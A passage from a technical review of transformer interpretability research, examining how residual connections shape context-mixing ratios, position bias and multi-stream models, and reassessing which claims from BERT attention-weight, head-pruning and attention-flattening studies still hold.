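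A cumulative measure can appear to show the opposite trend. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) took the vector that enters the feed-forward network in GPT-2 Medium and subtracted the token's embedding (its input vector, including position). Balogh calls the remainder the contextual contribution. Its length grew from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23, the last layer (counting from 0), while the embedding's length stayed at about 3.1.

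The remainder includes the output of every earlier feed-forward network, so not all of it is context. For example, the first token of a text has no context, but its remainder isn't zero, because attention to itself and the feed-forward networks have already added vectors computed from that token alone. Balogh also describes collecting the feed-forward inputs after layer normalization. If these lengths were measured on those normalized inputs, part of the growth could come from differences in γ between layers.

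The remainder's share of the two lengths rises from 67% to 76%. Even if the remainder were all context and the lengths were those of the residual vector, this rise would be compatible with a falling mixing ratio, because the accumulated total can grow while each layer adds proportionally less. To grow from 6.3 to 9.7 over 22 layers, the remainder needs an addition of only about 1.6 per layer, if the additions are equally long and at right angles to the remainder so far. That is about 21% of the full vector's length at the start and 15% at the end.

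Balogh also reports a cosine of about −0.35 between the remainder and the embedding. At that angle, the remainder cancels 2.2 of the embedding's norm of 3.1 in layer 1, and all of it by layer 23. Even when a residual connection copies a vector unscaled, later additions can cancel it.

### Residual connections and position bias

Language models often use information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) attributes the advantage of early tokens to causal masking. Each layer combines vectors that already include information from earlier tokens, so the influence of those tokens compounds with depth. But in a model with only attention, the first token eventually has all the influence, which does not happen in trained models.

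Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add the residual connection. They use rollout with an adjustable share of attention, w, and examine the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. A small case shows the effect. With three tokens, two layers and attention spread evenly over the permitted tokens, the shares in the last token's final vector are:

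| Share of attention, w | First token | Second token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 12% | 75% |

With a residual connection, the middle token has the smallest share. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that lowering w can only move influence towards later positions. Under a causal mask, attention moves weight to the same position or an earlier one, while the residual connection leaves it in place.

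The proof assumes that, for any k, a later token never gives a larger share of its attention to the first k tokens than an earlier token does. In the averaged matrices that Herasimchyk and colleagues built for real models, at most 0.42% of comparisons violated this condition, and by tiny amounts. The theory also holds the attention pattern fixed when w changes, and it leaves out layer normalization and the feed-forward networks. It does not guarantee a U-shaped curve, and they give a three-token counterexample in which the middle token has the most influence.

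In models of unlimited depth, every token keeps some influence on its own vector if the sum of w over all layers is finite. If the sum grows without limit, and no permitted attention weight gets arbitrarily close to zero, all influence moves to the first token. A fixed half residual always leads to this collapse.

To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured w in ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They compared each position's predicted influence with gradients of the next-token probability, averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. They measured error as the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move to make the two curves match. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the error averaged 0.62 for predictions without a residual connection, 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.09 with the measured share. Using blank-out instead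 of gradients gave almost the same result.

The way they measure w matters. With X for the vectors entering the block, A for attention's output and Y for their sum, they use the Shapley value of attention's contribution to the length of Y:

w = (‖Y‖ + ‖A‖ − ‖X‖) / (2‖Y‖)

If X has length 10 and A has length 3, w is 23% when they point the same way, 16% when they are at right angles and zero when they point in opposite directions. A simple length ratio, ‖A‖ / (‖X‖ + ‖A‖), gives 23% in all three cases. On one dataset, this ratio had an average error of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the Shapley version. The length ratio did worse in all five models that use rotary position encoding, including Qwen2.5-72B, where its error was 0.48 and the Shapley version's was 0.12. It did better in three of the other five models.

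The length ratio is close to the mixing ratio, so this is evidence against inserting mixing ratios directly into rollout for these decoders, but not against using the ratio to measure a single block. Within a block, context that opposes the residual vector still counts as context.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the theory's predictions by multiplying every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and recording the influence of the first and last 26 positions. All 24 changes were in the predicted direction, although four were too small to rule out chance. The changes were generally smaller than predicted. In Qwen3-8B, for example, weakening attention raised the last 26 positions' share of the influence by 2.3 percentage points instead of the predicted 7.0.

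On texts of 2,048 tokens, the measured share was only slightly better than the fixed half in some models. In BLOOM-7B, its error was 0.14, compared with 0.15 for the fixed half.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, objects that shares measured in trained models cannot show that the bias comes from the architecture. Chowdhury studied untrained models, where attention is nearly uniform, and derived a formula in which the residual connection produces a separate spike at the last token. The formula's rank correlation with gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model was 0.99, and removing the rotary position encoding made almost no difference. The U-shape remained after training.

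This is good evidence that the bias doesn't require training. However, w in the formula is a fitted constant, so the experiment doesn't test a measured residual share. Neither study directly tests whether the influence curve explains why models retrieve facts poorly from the middle of a text.

### Models with several residual streams

Some recent models replace each token's single residual vector with several, called streams. In Hyper-Connections, attention and the feed-forward network each read a weighted combination of a token's streams and write their output back with another set of weights. A small matrix, the residual mixer, recombines the streams as they pass to the next component. A variant called mHC requires the mixer's entries to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one, which keeps repeated mixing from amplifying the vectors.

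*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and four streams of 4,096 numbers per token. It compares the mixing matrices at the model's 86 attention and feed-forward components with the identity matrix, which would carry each stream forward separately. The mean absolute difference per entry was 0.028. Because each row sums to one, a stream takes an average of 5.6% of its weight from the other three. This share is about 9% in layers 0 to 21 and 2% in layers 22 to 42.

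This mixing takes place between the streams of one token and adds no information from other tokens, so 5.6% is not a context-mixing ratio and isn't comparable with BERT-base's 18.8%.

A mixer close to the identity can still matter, because small exchanges between streams compound. If a stream keeps 91% of its weight at each of the 44 early components, less than 2% remains in that stream after all 44. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the early mixers with the identity, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 41%, compared with only 1.9% when they replaced the later mixers.

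Applying the decomposition to such a model requires a separate split for each stream. Let H_sr be the mixer's weight from stream r to stream s, and p_s the weight with which attention writes to stream s. For token i, the parts of stream s are

own part = Σ_r H_sr x_i^(r) + p_s a_i, summed context = p_s Σ_{j≠i} a_j

where a_j now comes from the weighted combination of token j's streams that attention reads. In mHC, all these weights depend on the token, so the split holds them fixed, as it does the attention weights. Zhao and colleagues note that other designs differ. Hy4-preview fixes the mixer at the identity, which reduces the first sum to x_i^(s), while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses gates that depend on the data, and any gate on the residual path would have to multiply the own part.

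One block can then have very different ratios in different streams. Suppose the summed context and each stream's own part all have length 10, and attention writes to the four streams with weights of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. The ratios are 47%, 9%, 0% and 0%. Joining the streams into one long vector gives 31%, but the next component doesn't read them equally. If it reads only the last two streams, it receives none of the context that attention just added.

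## Which conclusions from attention-only studies survive

Many widely repeated claims about attention in BERT date from 2019, before anyone had measured how much the residual connection contributes to a block's output. Researchers concluded from attention weights that a token's new vector comes mostly from other tokens, that some heads track grammar, and that BERT uses [SEP] heavily. Other researchers removed heads or flattened their attention patterns and found that performance barely changed. These experiments don't depend on interpreting attention weights correctly, but one explanation for their results is weaker than it looks, and it depends on the low mixing ratio.

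### Other tokens as the main source of a vector

Clark and colleagues found that most of BERT-base's 144 heads put little weight on the current token. Four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token on average, and five gave more than half to the next one. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention widely, usually giving no single word more than 10%, so their output is roughly an average of the whole text. Judging by the weights, each layer seems to rebuild every token from its surroundings.

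Attention weights overstate how much a single block mixes context. In BERT-base, they imply an average mixing ratio of 97.1%, but the actual average is 18.8% because the block adds attention's output to the token's existing vector, which has a much larger norm.

The claim may still hold for the whole model, because small additions compound over 12 blocks. By the rough estimate given earlier, only about 8% of the weight in a final BERT-base vector lies on the path that never leaves the token's position. Anyone who makes the claim therefore needs to specify whether it concerns one block or the whole model.

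### Heads that track grammar and coreference

Clark and colleagues also treated each head as a simple parser. For every word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction and compared it with human annotations of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Their baseline always predicted the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word. The table shows the best head's percentage accuracy for each of several relations.

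| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun that modifies another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

No attention head is good at grammar in general, but some are very good at one grammatical relation. Another head links words that refer to the same person or thing. It found a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a method that matches the main words of the two phrases and 69% for a system of hand-written rules.

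Counting the residual connection changes none of these figures, because the test considers only other words and the residual connection doesn't change their ranking within a block. Vector length and layer normalization could change some guesses, especially where two words have similar weights. Repeating the test with vector lengths after normalization would show how many. Accuracy might rise, as it did when Kobayashi and colleagues used lengths instead of weights to align words in a translation model.

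The residual connection affects how much each head contributes to a block's output. Before normalization, the summed context in an average BERT-base block is 0.287 times as long as the token's own part. If the 12 heads supplied equally long context vectors at right angles to one another, each vector would be about 8% as long as the token's own part. Layer normalization's learned scale, γ, can then amplify some heads' contributions relative to others, because each head's output passes through its own slice of the output projection and so lies in a subspace of at most 64 of the 768 dimensions.

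A head can match a grammatical relation almost perfectly without the model relying on it. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues found two heads that tend to connect words with related roles in a described event, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any of the seven language tasks they tested.

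*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) reports a more favourable result for specialized heads. The researchers gradually removed heads from the encoder of a translation model and found that those with clear functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or to a verb's object, lasted longest. When 17 of the 48 heads remained, they still covered every function the researchers had identified. With fewer heads, some functions moved to other heads, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammar as well.

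The two results are compatible. Disabling one head may not hurt performance because another head has the same function, or because the task doesn't require that relation. To show that BERT uses a grammar head, researchers would have to remove it, along with any others that track the same relation, and test the model on sentences where the correct answer depends on that relation.

### Heavy attention to [SEP]

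Kovaleva and colleagues found that in fine-tuned BERT models, earlier layers attend strongly to [CLS] and later layers to [SEP]. For most tasks, [SEP] also gets the highest attention weight from the final [CLS] vector, which the classifier uses. If attention weights measured how much the model uses each token, its decisions would be based largely on a separator.

Clark and colleagues rejected that interpretation in 2019, and the short vectors that [SEP] contributes support their view. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to put its weight somewhere. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes the same problem in a simplified model, where heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones. A modified softmax that lets the weights sum to less than one reduced the problem.

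This works only because of the residual connection. Without it, the short vector would be the whole output, and layer normalization would rescale it to the usual length.

Clark and colleagues' other evidence, the small gradients for attention to [SEP], takes direction into account as well as length. The gradient of the loss with respect to one attention weight is

∂L/∂α_ij = f(x_j) · ∂L/∂o_i

where L is the training loss and o_i is the head's output for token i. It is small if the transformed vector f(x_j) is short, or if it points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss.

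But a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and [SEP] receives a lot of attention weight. Suppose [SEP] has a weight of 0.5 and an ordinary word has 0.005. Even if the gradient for [SEP] is a hundred times smaller, multiplying weight by gradient gives both tokens the same estimated effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, shrinking the first token's short value vector made predictions steadily worse. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that BERT uses [SEP] heavily, but it also doesn't show that BERT could do without it. Setting the value vectors of [SEP] to zero in layers 6 to 10, with the attention weights fixed, would test this directly.

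### Removing heads and flattening their patterns

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI by setting their outputs to zero. When they kept only the best head in one layer and left the other layers intact, accuracy fell by at most 0.96 percentage points, and none of the 12 changes was statistically significant. They then removed heads from all layers, starting with the least important. They could remove up to 40% of the heads without a noticeable effect, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. On SST-2, they could remove about 60% before the sharp drop.

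Voita and colleagues removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model, and BLEU, a measure of translation quality, fell by only 0.15 points from 29.6. On film subtitles, they kept four heads and BLEU fell by 0.25 points. With four heads left across six layers, at least two layers had no attention, and the residual connection carried each token past the missing attention. Unlike Michel and colleagues, they continued to train the encoder during pruning, which let the remaining parts adapt.

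Two other studies kept the heads but made them weight every token equally. In one, Kovaleva and colleagues found that flattening one well-chosen head in this way improved results by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Flattening the whole first layer improved results by 3.2 points on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. On QNLI and MNLI, flattening a layer lowered results by up to 0.2 points. The RTE gain was the largest in the study, but it is weak evidence that learned attention does harm, because the validation set has only 277 examples and 3.2 points is about nine answers.

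Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, used BERT's vectors to predict the brain activity of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Making attention uniform in any one of the first six layers improved predictions from that layer's vectors when the model received up to 25 words of context. Doing so in a deeper layer made predictions worse, except in the last layer. They also replaced the altered layer's value matrices with identity matrices, so the improvement can't be attributed to uniform attention alone.

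On grammar tests, flattening at least one of the early layers also significantly improved BERT's choice of verb or pronoun for 8 of 13 sentence types, but no single change helped with every type. Flattening layer 2 raised accuracy from 85% to 93% when a prepositional phrase separated subject and verb, but lowered it from 79% to 72% for one kind of relative clause.

### Is the low mixing ratio the reason?

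Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) suggest that the low mixing ratio may explain all four results, because the residual connection and layer normalization greatly reduce the influence of attention on the output. This is plausible for small changes. If a head adds a vector 8% as long as the token's own part and at right angles to it, removing the head rotates the block's output by less than 5 degrees. Later layers then receive an input very similar to their training inputs.

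The explanation fits the flattening experiments less well, because each flattened head still mixes context by adding an average over the whole text to every token. These experiments therefore show that the model can often do without the learned attention pattern in one layer, but they don't show that it can do without context.

This explanation also implies that changes to attention should do more damage in BERT-base's early layers, where the model mixes in more context. Toneva and Wehbe found the reverse. With layer 11 flattened, BERT did no better than the original on 12 of the 13 sentence types, while flattening early layers often helped. Most of these tests involve a [MASK] token, whose mixing ratio remains relatively high in later layers. That might explain the harm in layer 11, but not the improvement in the early layers.

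### Short vectors can decide the output

A more basic problem is that the mixing ratio measures only length, while a vector's effect also depends on its direction. Suppose a token's own part is (10, 0), and the context adds (0, 1) if the subject is singular and (0, −1) if it is plural. The mixing ratio is 1/11, or 9%, in both cases. If a later layer sets the verb's number from the sign of the second coordinate, the context alone determines the result, because the token's own part is zero in that coordinate.

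BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so a short added vector can still be decisive. BERT's high accuracy on the cue-word tests in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* is consistent with this.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an experiment on the direction of a single head's output. For each source token, the researchers keep only the part of the output that lies along the direction for predicting that token, and only if it lowers that prediction. They then check how much of the head's effect remains. A measure of length can't distinguish the part they keep from an equally long vector unrelated to the prediction.

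Michel and colleagues' own method of choosing heads also depends on direction. They rank head h by

I_h = average of |o_h · ∂L/∂o_h|

where o_h is the head's output. A long output gets a score of zero if it is at right angles to the gradient, and a short one can score highly if it lies along it. The heads they could safely remove were therefore those with little estimated effect on the loss, which need not be the ones with the shortest outputs. Comparing the lengths of the removed and remaining heads' outputs would show how closely the two are related.

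Redundancy among heads is a rival explanation that doesn't involve the residual connection. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives an example from a language model with 16 heads in its first layer. Removing any one of four heads lowered accuracy on a test task from 84.3% to between 59.6% and 83.1%. Removing all four lowered it to 15.1%, while removing four other heads left it at 84.7%. The combined loss of 69 points is nearly twice the sum of the four separate losses, so the heads must be partly redundant. A study that removed only one head at a time would underestimate how much the model's accuracy depends on them.

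*Specialization of softmax attention heads* reports similar redundancy in its simplified model. With H heads and F hidden features in the data, about H − F heads are expendable. For example, if a model had 12 heads and the data had four features, about eight heads could be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also explains safe pruning by the heads' capacity, in particular how many dimensions their keys have for representing relations without interference. Neither account requires attention's output to have a small norm.

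Researchers could test these explanations by replacing a head's output with a random vector of the same length, which should do little harm if heads are expendable because their outputs are short. If heads are expendable because other heads supply the same information, removing groups of similar heads should do much more harm than removing unrelated heads with outputs of the same total length.

### Constant patterns compared with no mixing

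In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention matrices with a constant matrix averaged over many texts, in all layers at once. They then trained small classifiers on the vectors of the otherwise unchanged model. Across six versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a related encoder) and six tasks, performance fell by an average of 8% relative to the original. Replacing half of the matrices usually made little difference.

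Hassid and colleagues point out that constant matrices still bring in context. In about 90% of them, much of the weight was on the token itself or its neighbours. For comparison, the researchers also tested a fixed pattern that favours nearby tokens, a pattern in which each token attends only to itself, and no attention at all. The last two let no context into a token's vector. The table gives their results for RoBERTa-base.

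| Task | Original | Average pattern | Nearby tokens | Only itself | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people, places and organizations | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
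| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The names task is the clearest test because its classifier receives one token's vectors at a time, so only attention can supply information about the neighbouring words. Using a constant attention pattern lowers the score by 0.03, and removing attention altogether lowers it by a further 0.32. RoBERTa-large gives almost the same result, scoring 0.93 with normal attention, 0.89 with a constant pattern and 0.57 without attention. Performance on this task therefore depends far more on having context than on having a different attention pattern for each text.

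In the four sentence-level tasks, the classifier combines the vectors of all tokens, so it can use words from the whole text even when the model does not mix tokens. This makes the drop in performance from removing attention look smaller. The paraphrase scores are weak evidence because some models without input-dependent attention barely beat a classifier that always gives the most common answer.

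The average drop of 8% understates how much some tasks depend on learned patterns. With constant patterns, the CoLA score falls by a third, which makes sense because grammar depends on how particular words relate. MNLI accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.69, a loss of 12% of the original accuracy but 20% of the accuracy above random guessing among three answers.

Removing attention could lower scores partly because later layers receive unfamiliar inputs, rather than because context is lost. The pattern that favours nearby tokens provides a partial check, because it is also unfamiliar to the model. It scores 0.77 on names, compared with 0.55 when each token attends only to itself. Restoring some context therefore recovers much of the loss, even with a crude, unfitted pattern.

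Constant patterns did more harm when BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa had to predict masked words, raising the loss by 1 to 1.5 from around 2. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialization in that task. As evidence, they cite ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task and saw its loss rise by only 0.44. But ELECTRA's loss was already 3.51, so its predictions had less room to get worse, and predicting masked words may require more precise use of context.

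Hassid and colleagues also found that better models generally lose more performance when their attention patterns are made constant. RoBERTa performed better than BERT in their tests, although its base version has a lower mixing ratio (16.2% against 18.8%). Evidently, a model with a lower ratio doesn't necessarily depend less on its attention patterns.

Results from later experiments that remove attention from whole layers depend on the task, the layer and whether the model can adapt. In the model from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing all 16 first-layer heads raised the language-modelling loss from 1.71 to 3.96. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) reports that large language models could sometimes work without attention in their top layers on three datasets, including questions about capital cities and news articles. Their performance on maths exercises, however, always fell to chance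 level.

*Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) gives one reason why upper layers might be expendable. In Llama 2, deeper layers change the vectors less than earlier ones, except for the last layer, which changes them most. But the failures on maths show that a small change can still be essential.

Some newer models combine two kinds of attention. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 18 layers of linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, and six layers of ordinary attention. Removing the linear-attention layers lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 48.9% to 25.0%, which is chance level. Removing the ordinary attention layers lowered it to 21.4%. The model failed in both cases even though the remaining attention layers still did some mixing.

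In some cases, attention hardly matters. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) found that transformers for forecasting time series performed about as well on most datasets with all attention weights set to zero. *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner* (2024) removed 40% of the attention layers from a vision model, DeiT-B, without lowering its accuracy, but trained the rest of the network to compensate. That result shows that a network can learn to work with less attention, but it doesn't show that the original network made little use of it.

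### The status of each claim

The low mixing ratio helps explain why a model tolerates small changes to attention. It doesn't show that the context attention adds is unimportant, and the experiments that remove mixing from language models mostly suggest that this context matters.

| Claim | Status | Measurement that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| In one block, a token's new vector comes mostly from other tokens | Unsupported, and false on average in BERT and RoBERTa | A mixing ratio above 50% for most tokens |
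| A token's final vector comes mostly from other tokens | Needs restatement as an estimate for the whole model | A decomposition through all layers, including the feed-forward networks |
| Some heads give their highest weight to a grammatical partner or an earlier mention | Standing | The same test with vector lengths after normalization, to extend the claim from weights to contributions |
| BERT relies on those heads for grammar | Needs restatement for particular heads and tasks | Removal of all heads that track a relation, tested on sentences that depend on it |
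| Heavy attention to [SEP] means heavy use of [SEP] | Unsupported | A large rise in loss after setting its value vectors to zero |
| Models can lose many heads with little harm | Standing, up to a limit that varies by model and task | Joint removal of heads on several tasks, without retraining |
| Flat or constant patterns do little harm, so context matters little | Needs restatement: some models can manage without many input-dependent patterns | Constant patterns compared with no mixing, using a classifier that sees one token at a time |
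| Pruning is harmless because the mixing ratio is low | Unsupported as a full explanation | Harm that follows the length of a head's output, after accounting for direction and redundancy |
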